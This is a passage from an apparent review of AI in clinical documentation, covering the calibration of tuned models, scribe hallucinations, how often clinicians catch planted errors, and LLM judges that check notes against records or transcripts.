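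A model trained on clinical text can still make large errors in predicted risk. Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *MedJev*, describe a small open model of the same name that outputs probabilities instead of text. They adapted it on hospital notes but gave it no labels for the test tasks. Its AUROC for deaths in hospital was 92.6%, about as good as a conventional model trained on up to 1,000 labelled patients. But it predicted an average 31.2% risk of death when only 2.6% of patients died. Its untuned base model, Qwen3.5-9B, was even worse calibrated.

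The remedy was simple. Lee and colleagues used labelled patients to fit two numbers, a and b, that correct every prediction:

ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a × ln(p / (1 − p)) + b

Here p is the model's original probability and p′ is the corrected one. If a is 1 and b is −2.8, for instance, a risk of 31% becomes about 3% and a risk of 80% becomes about 20%. The patients stay in the same order of risk. With 50 labelled patients, the average gap between predicted and actual death rates fell from 29 percentage points to about three. A hospital should probably use more than 50, because at a death rate of 2.6% a group that small would contain only one or two deaths.

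Local labels also improved some rankings. A conventional model needed only about 100 labelled visits to match MedJev at predicting which emergency patients the hospital would admit, a decision that depends partly on local practice. MedJev did slightly worse on this task than its untuned base model (74.2% against 76.9%), although it was better at predicting deaths. The notes used to adapt MedJev came from the same Boston hospital as the test patients, which may have inflated its results.

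### The case for general-purpose models

Specialised models have repeatedly lost their lead to newer general ones. In early 2023, *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) found that clinical models with only 345 million parameters substantially outperformed much larger prompted models at interpreting clinical text. Later that year, researchers at Microsoft and OpenAI reported the opposite for medical exams. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, compared GPT-4 with the best specialised models, including Med-PaLM 2, which Google had fine-tuned for medicine. They left GPT-4's weights alone and changed only how they asked:

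1. Software found solved exam questions similar to the new one and added them to the prompt.
2. GPT-4 itself had written the step-by-step reasoning for those examples.
3. GPT-4 answered several times with the options in a different order, and the most common answer won.

GPT-4 then made 27% fewer errors than the best specialised system on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and became the first model to score above 90%. The prompts contained worked examples, so this was not zero-shot use, and the test used exam questions rather than patient records. Still, the result showed that a medical model's advantage could disappear within months without anyone training a new medical model. Since then, developers have trained general-purpose models to reason at length before they answer, so users no longer need such elaborate prompts.

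*ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence for general models on real records. The researchers gave models the notes from patients' first 24 hours in hospital and asked them to predict which patients would die during the stay. With prompts alone, DeepSeek-R1 reached an AUROC of 90.8% and GPT-5 reached 89.8%. GatorTron, an older clinical model fine-tuned for the task, reached 88.0%. General-purpose models with extra medical training showed no clear advantage over ordinary ones, and several older medical models could not follow the instructions well enough to be included.

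The general models led by three points on notes, which Zhu and colleagues call decisive, but chance could easily produce that gap in a test set of only 200 patients, 20 of whom died. The more remarkable result is that the untuned models did about as well as a model fine-tuned on thousands of cases from the same hospital.

Zhu and colleagues' readmission results contradict the NYU study. GPT-5 scored 86.3% from discharge summaries, well above any untuned model's score at NYU. This may be partly because Zhu and colleagues counted a death within 30 days of discharge as a readmission, and deaths seem easier to predict. Clinicians also rated the best model's explanations for these predictions only 2.8 out of 5 for accuracy and safety, so the high score needs confirmation in a larger group of patients.

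Trained models still did better than general-purpose models on structured data. In predicting deaths in hospital, a model designed for record data scored 94.3% and GPT-5 scored 81.3%. With only ten training examples, the best conventional model fell to 80.0%, while GPT-4o, with worked examples in its prompt, scored 86.0%. A general-purpose model is therefore most attractive for prediction when a hospital has few past cases, as with a rare or new disease.

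Tuned models also cost money and go out of date. Training Lang1-1B took about 30 days on 64 high-end processors, which would cost roughly $180,000 at cloud prices. Jiang and colleagues compare this to a routine IT upgrade for a large health system, which seems fair, but the figure excludes staff costs, and a small hospital lacks the notes and engineers to do the same. *Training-Free Adaptation of New-Generation LLMs using Legacy Clinical Models* (2026) looks for ways to reuse older clinical models with newer general ones because retraining takes so many resources. A hospital may also be unable to tune the model it wants. *Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries* (2025) describes fine-tuning open models but not GPT-4 or Gemini, whose developers do not release the weights.

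Choosing a better general model can matter more than medical training. Lee and colleagues tested Google's general model Gemma and its medical version, MedGemma, on licensing exam questions. Gemma scored 39.7% and MedGemma scored 47.7%. Qwen3.5-9B, a general model about twice their size, scored 68.6%.

### Summarising and extracting

Very few studies directly compare tuned and untuned models on restating what a record says, but one of them favours tuning. In *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* (2025), reviewers compared clinical summaries by GPT-4o with those by an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on medical data. They preferred the tuned model for factuality 47% of the time and GPT-4o 25% of the time, with similar margins for clinical relevance and conciseness. This is good evidence that a small tuned model can compete with a large general one from 2024,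 but the preferences don't show how many errors either model made.

*MedMeta* (2026) compared MedGemma, a medically trained model, with Gemma on writing the conclusions of medical research reviews. When the models had to rely on what they had learned in training, an automatic grader rated MedGemma clearly higher. When they received the source studies, neither experts nor automatic graders found a significant difference. If the same holds for patient records, medical training should help least with summaries, because the model is given the source text. However, research abstracts are much tidier than records, and a model may need training on many hospital notes to interpret their abbreviations.

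The Finnish study of breast cancer records fits this explanation, since its most accurate model was a general one that had not been fine-tuned. *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) also finds no conclusive evidence that medical models consistently do better than general ones in daily practice.

Assigning billing codes falls somewhere between restating the record and predicting, because the diagnosis is in the record but the right code also depends on coding rules that are not. *Measuring Healthcare AI Where It Actually Works* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that AI models scored 88% on writing clinical notes and 56% on coding diagnoses. Training on correctly coded cases seems more likely to improve coding than note-writing.

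The Berlin study by Eminovic, Lindholz and colleagues (2025), *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, shows how many errors can remain after fine-tuning. The researchers collected 2,000 German reports on mechanical thrombectomy, a procedure that removes a clot from a brain artery after a stroke. Each report has detailed findings and a short conclusion. They fine-tuned seven open models on 1,900 reports to write the conclusion from the findings, and tested them on the other 100. Radiologists then checked the output of the best four models.

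All four models hallucinated at about the same rate, including BioMistral, which had already been trained on medical text. The most common hallucination put the treated artery on the wrong side, and the next most common named the wrong artery. In 53 of the reports, the findings contained other important information, such as a complication, but the models mentioned it in only 25% to 38% of these cases. In one example, no model mentioned a bleed during the procedure, and the summaries stated that there had been no complications.

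The training examples may be part of the problem. Some of the doctors' conclusions were incomplete, so a model trained to imitate them would learn to leave things out. A doctor who has seen the images can also write something in the conclusion that the findings don't mention, and a model trained on such pairs may learn to add facts that its source does not support.

The study does not show that tuning failed, because the researchers did not test the same models without it, and the untuned versions might have done much worse. The models were also small, with at most 9 billion parameters, and the researchers had compressed them to save memory. A larger tuned model would probably make fewer errors. But the commercial scribe in the comparison by Palm and colleagues uses some fine-tuned models, and 31% of its notes still contained hallucinations.

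### Testing a tuned model

Fine-tuning can change a model's error rate, but the developer still has to test the model to find out what that rate is. The developer can set some examples aside for this, but the test has to be designed to detect the right errors. The Berlin researchers first scored their models by how closely the output matched the wording of the doctors' conclusions. BioMistral scored highest on most of these measures, but radiologists then found hallucinations in 25 of its 100 summaries. A supplier that reports only such scores has not shown how often its product is wrong.

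Results from the developer's hospital may not hold elsewhere. Lang1 transferred well when Jiang and colleagues tested it on readmissions at a Boston hospital. The version fine-tuned on New York patients scored only 1.2 points lower than one fine-tuned on Boston patients. But both sites are large American teaching hospitals, and the test measured how well the model ranked patients by risk, not whether it could summarize a record accurately. Corrections do not always transfer either. When Lee and colleagues adjusted MedJev's confidence using exam questions, it became less well calibrated on a set of diagnostic cases.

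*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies of medical summarisation, of which only two had tested the model on data from another institution or population and only one had analysed the risks to patients. A hospital that buys a tuned model therefore needs an error count from its own records just as much as one that uses an untuned model. It needs a new count whenever the supplier retrains the model or replaces the general model it is built on, because the old count applies to software the hospital no longer uses.

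## Do clinicians catch the errors before they sign?

Clinicians often sign without catching the errors. In the most direct test so far, 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients and missed, on average, two thirds of the errors that researchers had planted. Other studies suggest that review can remove a larger share of errors, but in the one cited in reviews of AI scribes, professional editors made most of the corrections.

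Most deployments rely on clinicians' review of the drafts for their safety. Fox and colleagues note that in Great Britain, a scribe that summarises a consultation does not count as a medical device, provided a clinician reviews the summary. Their census of three scribes counted errors only in the drafts, so it can't show how many a clinician would have caught.

### Planted errors in replies to patients

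Biro and colleagues, who also tested two commercial scribes, published the planted-error study in 2025. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the set-up. Physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area each reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 typical patient messages and could edit each reply before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained an error:

- One misspelt the name of a medicine.
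- One gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination.
- One did not recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 13 to 15 of 20 physicians missed each error in AI-drafted messages to patients. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* gives the average share of errors missed as 66.6%. Only one physician corrected all four drafts that contained errors.

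Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least a fifth must have edited the draft without correcting the error. In a survey afterward, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

The study is small, and its results depend heavily on which four errors it used. Some physicians may have noticed the misspelt medicine and thought it too trivial to fix. They may have been less careful because no real patient was at risk, but they may also have had fewer interruptions than in a clinic. Checking a reply also differs from checking a visit note, because the patient's message is on the screen next to the draft, whereas a doctor checking a note usually relies on memory of the conversation.

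### Evidence that review helps

O'Kane and colleagues credit human review with reducing clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018). They studied 217 notes that doctors at two US health systems dictated in 2016, before hospitals used language models for this work. Professional transcriptionists corrected the software's text before the doctors reviewed and signed it. An error was clinically significant if it could plausibly change how a reader interpreted the note and so affect the patient's care.

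| Stage | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 138 (63.6%) | 468 | 8,161 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 | 461 |
| After the doctor signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 | 328 |

The two checks together reduced the number of notes with a significant error by 121, and the transcriptionists accounted for 106 of those. The doctors then removed about half of the remaining significant errors. The errors left for the doctors were presumably harder to spot, so they might have caught a larger share in unedited text. An AI scribe's draft usually goes straight to the doctor without a transcriptionist's check, so the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% is a poor guide to how well a doctor's review works alone.

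Some errors survived both checks. One doctor dictated a prescription for oxycodone, an opioid, every four hours as needed for pain. The software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor put it back, so the signed note called for a dose every four hours whether or not the patient needed it.

Doctors did better in a Korean test. Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, fine-tuned a small open model on emergency cases and used it to draft discharge notes for 50 others. Only one draft contained invented information, describing a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in. All six had already written their own note on the same patient during the test, so they knew the case better than a busy doctor might. One error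 is also too few to estimate how often doctors catch them.

### How many flawed notes get signed?

Suppose a scribe drafts 100 notes and 31 contain an error, about the rate in the census by Fox and colleagues. If doctors catch a third of the flawed notes, they correct about 10 and sign about 21. In general, if a share r of N drafts is flawed and doctors catch a share c of those:

flawed notes signed = N × r × (1 − c)

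The 31 comes from visit notes by commercial scribes and the one-third figure from replies to patients' messages, so 21 is an illustration, not an estimate. If doctors cleared flawed notes of errors at the rate Zhou and colleagues observed after transcription (15 of 32), they would sign about 16 flawed notes. At the rate in the Korean test (five of six), they would sign about five. A hospital can't tell where it falls in this range without measuring how often its own doctors catch errors.

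The catch rate may also fall as the software improves. Biro and colleagues suggest that their physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine, and Fox and colleagues report that delegates at a British regulator's workshop had the same worry. A better scribe could still be safer overall. If nobody checked the drafts, the doctor's signature would add no protection, but if only 15 of 100 drafts were flawed, 15 flawed notes would enter the record, fewer than the 21 in the example.

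### What edits show, and what they don't

Someone has to compare signed notes with recordings or source documents to find out how many errors doctors miss. Measuring how much doctors change is much easier, because software can compare the draft with the final version. The scribe pilot by Taylor and colleagues, for instance, included the vendor's figure for the percentage of note content that physicians edited.

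Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, looked at the edits themselves. They compared drafts with final versions for 200 notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, who used two commercial scribes of unknown make-up. They grouped the changes into 713 passages and sorted them by subject. A passage could belong to several groups:

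| Subject of the edit | Share of edited passages |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medicines | 27.3% |
| Diagnoses | 25.9% |
| Past medical history | 18.9% |
| Terminology and abbreviations | 11.6% |
| Tone and degree of certainty | 7.2% |

Clinicians edit the content as well as the wording. In one example, a clinician changed a dose of the epilepsy drug Keppra from "one pump" to 500 milligrams, apparently correcting a transcription error. Clinicians also changed "due to" to "likely due to" and replaced general descriptions with the measurements their specialty expects.

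The study can't show how accurate the drafts were or how many errors the clinicians missed. Guo and colleagues included only notes that someone had edited, had no recordings, and did not check whether the drafts or the final versions were right. A change from "cramping" to "cramping at night" could restore a detail the scribe left out or add one the patient never said aloud.

An edit rate has the same problem, since it includes changes of style and leaves out errors that nobody noticed. Suppose 30 of 100 drafts in one clinic contain an error, and the doctors correct ten of them and reword 20 sound drafts. In another clinic, ten of 100 drafts contain an error, and the doctors correct all ten and reword 20 sound drafts. Both clinics edit 30% of their drafts, but doctors in the first sign 20 flawed notes and doctors in the second sign none. A low edit rate is also ambiguous, because doctors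 might leave a draft unchanged if it is excellent or if they have not read it.

Edits can also make a document worse. In the Korean test, raters scored the edited notes slightly lower than the unedited drafts for correctness (4.38 out of 5 against 4.45) and completeness (4.23 against 4.34), although both scored higher than the notes physicians wrote unaided. The raters agreed poorly on correctness, and the gap was no longer statistically significant when the researchers counted only each rater's first look at a case. The edits did make the notes more concise.

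Clinicians answering real patients seem to edit more than those in the planted-error study. In one of the 23 studies covered by *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), Afshar and colleagues found that clinicians used only 2.6% of GPT-4's drafts with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* describes the need to edit drafts before sending as nearly universal. These findings are somewhat reassuring, but they don't show whether the edits fixed the errors. Clinicians also ignore most drafted replies, and an error in an unused draft never reaches the patient. A scribe's draft is harder to ignore because every visit needs a note.

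### Why checking is hard

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning. The best-known medical experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues, used mammograms. It is only an analogy for checking notes, because a radiologist judges an image with a suggested answer beside it, while a doctor checking a note compares text with a conversation or a record.

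Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product but the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Sánchez cautions that the error rate was far higher than in real screening systems and that the readings had no consequences. The experiment is therefore better evidence that wrong suggestions can mislead experts than of how often they will.

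Another experiment in the review is closer to the problem of omissions. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. If the same happens with notes, a doctor who would have remembered a penicillin allergy when writing from scratch may not notice that a tidy draft leaves it out.

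People may follow bad advice from a human as readily as bad advice from an AI. Sánchez cites a study in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about as much whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. A language model's errors are different because they read smoothly. The older software in the study by Zhou and colleagues once turned "lamotrigine therapy" into "layman will try therapy", which any attentive reader would question.

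Scribes still make some errors of this kind. Dutch-speaking cardiologists describe several in *Transforming Cardiology with AI*. In one, a scribe turned the blood pressure drug nebivolol into a Dutch phrase meaning "patient reports no fun". The same product wrote "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient had talked about previous cancer treatment. The cardiologists caught the chemotherapy line, but it is much easier to miss than the nebivolol error because it is a normal sentence in a medical note. Nobody seems to have measured how much fluent wording reduces the share of errors that clinicians catch. Sánchez presents this effect as a plausible risk, not a finding, as do Fox and colleagues.

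O'Kane and colleagues argue that omissions are especially hard to catch because the reader has to recognise what is absent. In the planted-error study, however, physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, as Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. But that comparison rests on only four drafts, and the physicians had the patient's message to remind them what the reply should cover. Omissions are probably hardest to catch in chart summaries. A doctor who has never met the patient has no memory to check the summary against, and finding everything it left out would mean reading the whole record, which takes hours for many patients.

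Delay makes it harder for doctors to check a note from memory. In the study of dictated notes, doctors signed a median of more than 23 hours after the corrected text was returned. By then they may have seen many other patients.

### Time saved and time spent checking

Checking a note by replaying the recording would take a doctor about as long as the visit itself. AI scribes can therefore save time only if doctors check less thoroughly than that, and how much they can check depends on how much time the scribe saves.

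In the Korean test, the median time to finish a discharge note, including review of the draft, fell from 69.5 to 32 seconds. Most other results are less impressive. O'Kane and colleagues cite a simulation in which clinicians took 4.5 minutes on average to edit each draft, and a trial of two commercial scribes in which only one reduced time spent on notes compared with usual care. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* reports a 26% reduction in the time to complete outpatient notes, but finds that speech recognition often shifts the work from writing to checking. It adds that independent tests find more errors than users think there are.

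Using language models to draft replies to patients has saved clinicians little or no time. Tai-Seale and colleagues (also covered by Hu and colleagues) found that physicians with access to GPT-4 drafts spent longer reading messages, took as long as before to reply, and sent longer replies. Garcia and colleagues found no change in reading or writing time, but clinicians reported less mental workload and exhaustion.

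Part of the problem is that many drafts are unnecessary. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that clinicians at a New York health system used 19.4% of drafts, and that the software also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that received no reply, which clinicians still had to look through. Drafts can also lack the context needed for a useful reply, according to a study of 146,000 conversations covered in Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026). Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) calls it the first large-scale study of its kind.

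These studies rarely measure both how long doctors spend on each note and how many errors they miss. If doctors spend less time per note, that could be because the drafts are good or because doctors have stopped reading them closely.

### Who is liable for a signed error?

The clinician who signs a note is professionally responsible for it, and *Transforming Cardiology with AI* makes no exception for notes written by AI scribes. That responsibility doesn't necessarily make the clinician the only party liable if an error in the note harms a patient. Sánchez describes accountability for AI-supported decisions as shared by the developer, the organisation that deploys the system and the person who uses it.

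According to Sánchez's summary, malpractice law treats negligence as a departure from the customary standard of care. Doctors have no settled custom for using medical AI yet, because some use it and others don't. A doctor may be liable for a misdiagnosis after following a wrong suggestion, or for ignoring available information after rejecting a correct one.

This dilemma mainly concerns diagnostic advice. A false statement in a visit note, such as a record of a lung exam that never happened, is probably harder to excuse, because the doctor was in the room and could have known it was false. A doctor who relies on a summary of an unfamiliar patient's record has a better excuse, but has still acted on a document without checking it. Guo and colleagues raise another legal concern, that scribes may commit doctors to firmer diagnoses than they intended.

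Sánchez cites a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol, which reports that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims that identify AI as a possible factor. Sokol advises doctors to record why they accepted or rejected an AI recommendation. Doctors could do this for a single diagnosis, but not for each of the 30 sentences in a note. The risk of a claim gives them a reason to check drafts carefully but no extra time to do it.

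### Changes that may help

A scribe or summary tool can link each statement to the passage it came from. In the hypothetical consultation about the cough, a doctor could click on "losartan 15 milligrams" and see "50" in the transcript, or click on "lungs clear" and find no supporting passage. These links should make invented and incorrect statements much quicker to check.

The evidence for such links is indirect. Sánchez cites a review of safeguards for language models that favours tying answers to identified sources, but the review covers decision support and tools for patients, not clinical notes. He also hypothesises that AI has helped in mammography and colonoscopy partly because a clinician can easily inspect the spot that the software marks.

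Links don't expose omissions, because if a note leaves out an allergy, there is no sentence to click on. They could also make doctors overconfident. Sánchez warns that explanations attached to AI output can raise trust without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones, and a note full of links might look verified to a doctor who opens none of them. Researchers could test links fairly by planting errors in notes, giving links to half of the reviewers and comparing how many errors each half caught.

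Software could help clinicians find omissions by listing facts from the source that the draft does not mention. Clinicians who worked from such lists confirmed several omissions in each of Gemini 2.5 Pro's hospital-course summaries, but a list will not include omissions that the software fails to detect.

A fixed checking routine costs almost nothing. Guo and colleagues recommend training clinicians to check the riskiest details every time, instead of just telling them to review the draft. Fox and colleagues suggest where to look:

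- allergies, medicines and doses
- physical examinations that could not have happened, such as one during a telephone call
- the patient's name and sex, if the record did not supply them
- the diagnosis that the doctor gave the patient
- plans that the note records as already done.

This routine would cover all four errors in the note about the cough. It is based on where scribes tend to err, but neither group tested whether doctors who use it catch more errors.

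General training in AI may not be enough for clinicians to catch a model's errors. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, worked through six invented cases with a language model's advice. Those who received deliberately wrong advice in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those who did not. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped somewhat.

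The way doctors correct a draft can also introduce errors. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye doctors answered 144 questions about cataract surgery by writing from scratch, editing a model's draft directly, or telling the model what to change. Telling the model what to change took less effort than editing directly, but it was less precise and introduced new errors. A doctor who asks the model to fix a dose therefore needs to reread the revised text.

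## Can a second model check the first?

A second model can check much of what a note contains, but it is poor at finding what the note leaves out. In one study, a model with access to patients' records agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in hospital-course summaries. In another, eight versions of a checking model did little better than guessing at telling a note with a missing fact from the complete version. The best method in that study flagged 37% of the notes with an omission.

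### How an LLM judge works

An LLM judge is a language model that checks or grades another model's output. Its prompt contains the draft, instructions on what to look for, and usually the source (a transcript or parts of the record). The judge returns a verdict, a score or a list of errors. A hospital could use one to warn a doctor about possible errors in a draft before the doctor signs it, or run it on thousands of signed notes to see whether the error rate is changing.

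Institutions want models that can check other models' output because clinicians can't audit every note. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) reports that 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours checking 13,290 statements against patients' records, with three clinicians checking each statement. Each check took almost two and a half minutes on average, so one clinician would need more than an hour to check a summary with 28 claims.

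*Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in healthcare, describes a judge that took 22 seconds to score a summary, while a physician took about ten minutes. Its scores agreed well with the physicians' (0.818 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). For finding errors, though, judges that check individual statements are more useful than those that only give an overall score.

### Checking statements against the record

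The system that Chung and colleagues built, also called VeriFact, runs on Llama 3.1 70B, a general-purpose model steered by prompts alone. It works in four steps:

1. The model splits a summary into statements, which are either whole sentences or simpler claims.
2. It splits the notes in the patient's record into facts in the same way, and the software stores them in a searchable database.
3. For each statement, the software retrieves up to 50 of the most relevant facts.
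4. The model compares the statement with these facts, labels it "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed", and gives a reason.

In one example, a summary stated that a patient needed a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. The nursing notes showed that staff had inserted the tube for a procedure and removed it soon afterwards, so the judge labelled the statement "not supported".

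The researchers tested VeriFact on summaries for 100 patients from MIMIC-III. In the 2025 version of the paper, VeriFact agreed with clinicians on up to 92.7% of statements in model-written summaries. HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026) gives 93.2% for the final version of the paper and puts the highest agreement between clinicians at 88.5%.

This comparison favours VeriFact because the researchers compared it with the majority opinion of three clinicians, which removes many individual slips, but compared the clinicians with one another. In the 2025 version, VeriFact's 92.7% was also for whole sentences, while the clinicians' 88.5% was for simple claims. On simple claims, VeriFact scored 88.8%, about the same as the clinicians.

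A judge model can also have high agreement with clinicians and still miss most errors. If 90% of statements are correct, a judge that approves everything will be right 90% of the time while catching no errors. The clinicians seldom agreed on which statements were errors. Among statements in model-written summaries that at least one of the three clinicians labelled "not supported", two clinicians gave the same label only about a third of the time.

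VeriFact depends on finding the right parts of the record. With five retrieved facts per statement instead of 50, agreement on simple claims fell from 89% to 71%. VeriFact also did worse on summaries that doctors had written. Even with the two negative labels merged, agreement was only about 79%, largely because the doctors knew things that the database did not contain. The judge may likewise flag a true detail that a doctor adds from memory when editing a draft.

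VeriFact also treats the record as true, so it will label an error "supported" if the summary copied it from an earlier note. Like any check that starts from the summary's statements, it cannot find omissions.

### Better prompts for finding errors

Some judge models look for errors in a note without seeing its source. *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill, 2026) tested whether models could tell if a clinical text contained an error. It used MEDEC, a public set of clinical texts that each contain either no error or one planted error.

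The researchers improved the prompts with a method called GEPA. GEPA runs a prompt on training examples, has a model read an explanation of each mistake and rewrite the prompt, and keeps the versions that do best. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 66.9% to 78.5%, while two doctors scored 79.6% and 71.6%. On the part of the test drawn from real hospital notes, GPT-5 improved from 57.6% to 72.9%, still below both doctors (76.0% and 77.2%).

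Without the source, a judge can only catch statements that look medically wrong. It might flag a losartan dose of 15 milligrams, because tablets don't normally come in that strength, but a wrong dose of 25 milligrams would look fine. MEDEC also contains no omissions, so a good score on it doesn't show whether a judge can find missing facts.

### A test for omissions

Fox and colleagues, who ran the census of three commercial scribes, tested judges on omissions in a companion paper in August 2026. They needed pairs of notes that differed by only one error.

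Fox and colleagues compared 98 reference notes with the transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. Clinicians had written the notes for two public collections of consultations, one British and one American, and researchers often score AI notes against such references. The British notes averaged 10.7 discrepancies and the American notes 7.1. Missing facts were the most common problem in the British notes, and some notes turned a clinician's tentative opinion into a definite diagnosis. If these notes were used as the answer key for testing a judge model, the judge would be marked wrong for correctly reporting a missing fact that the clinician had also left out. The standard for discrepancies was strict, though, since a good short note can leave out some of what a patient says.

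The researchers therefore built their own key from the transcripts:

1. A model listed the facts in each transcript without seeing any note.
2. Three further model checks looked for unsupported, trivial or missing items in the list.
3. The researchers used the list to repair the reference note, which became the "clean" note.
4. They made a flawed copy by removing, adding or altering one fact, and models from different families checked the omissions.

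To test the first step, they ran it on consultations for which people had already written lists of facts. It recovered 646 of 650.

Removing a fact was difficult because about a third of the facts appeared more than once in a note. Of the attempts to remove every trace of a fact, 44% failed the check, mostly because the fact was still there or the note no longer read naturally. The researchers also made pairs in which they deliberately left a trace. The finished set has 500 pairs, 298 with an omission and 202 with added or altered content. The main results use 495 of them.

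### Why judges miss omissions

Fox and colleagues first measured how well a judge could tell the two notes in a pair apart. If s₁ is the judge's score for the flawed note and s₀ its score for the clean one, then:

paired discrimination = P(s₁ < s₀) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀)

A judge that always gives the flawed note a lower score gets 1, and one that guesses gets 0.5. The researchers tried eight designs with a model from OpenAI's GPT family. They varied whether the judge checked only accuracy or also completeness, whether it gave a yes-or-no answer or a score out of ten, and whether they asked it once or eight times.

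The eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. Two of the designs gave similar results with a Gemini model, at 0.95 and 0.96 on added or altered content and 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions. Using a judge from a different company is therefore unlikely to fix the low scores on omissions.

In practice, a judge receives one note, with no clean copy to compare it with. Tested this way, the design with the highest paired score for omissions flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of clean notes, a difference that could be due to chance. Two of the designs that asked for completeness flagged over 40% of notes with an omission, but also 32% of clean ones, so the instruction mostly made the judge flag more notes of both kinds. Prompt optimisation with GEPA had helped on MEDEC, but it brought no gain that carried over to new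 consultations when the judge had to answer without reasoning first.

The likely explanation is that an omission leaves the judge no text to check against the transcript.

### Listing the facts first

The remedy is to give the judge something specific to look for. Fox and colleagues built a version that works fact by fact:

1. **List.** A model reads only the transcript and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 per consultation.
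2. **Grade.** A second check removes duplicates and unsupported items, and grades each remaining fact as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. **Check.** The judge looks for each fact in the note and decides whether it is fully there, partly there or absent. Another check reviews the facts it marked absent.
4. **Decide.** The software flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

For the invented consultation about the cough, the list would include the penicillin allergy, the switch from ramipril to losartan and the kidney test. The judge would check the note for the allergy and mark it absent. If the second step had graded the allergy as critical, the doctor would receive a flag naming it.

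The decision rule strongly affects how many omissions are caught. A simpler rule, which flags notes that contain too few of the listed facts, catches fewer because one missing fact out of 38 hardly changes the total. Clean notes scored 95.3% on average and notes with an omission scored 92.9%. On held-out consultations, a cut-off on this score caught 7.6% of notes with an omission, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% using the same verdicts. Both had a false-alarm rate of 2.1%.

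Asking for a separate verdict on each fact also matters. When the researchers gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for one overall score, its paired discrimination on omissions rose only from 0.57 to 0.63. A simpler version of the fact-by-fact method, without the grading, reached 0.79 on the same pairs.

The second version puts the whole procedure into one prompt, which GEPA had generated during an early search. The prompt tells the model to list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each. It worked poorly until the researchers let the model reason at length before answering. They flagged a note if it scored below 10 out of 10 in at least two of three runs.

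| | Fact by fact | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Clean notes flagged (false alarms) | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Paired discrimination, added or altered content | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 for one run |
| What the doctor receives | The missing fact, its grade and a quote from the transcript | A score below 10 |

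The single prompt catches more and is cheaper, even if running it three times triples its cost. But from its flag, the doctor knows only to reread the note, while with the fact-by-fact flag they also know what to look for. The fact-by-fact version is also poor at catching invented content, because an invented finding such as "lungs clear" is not on its list of facts to check. A hospital using that version would need a second judge to detect hallucinations.

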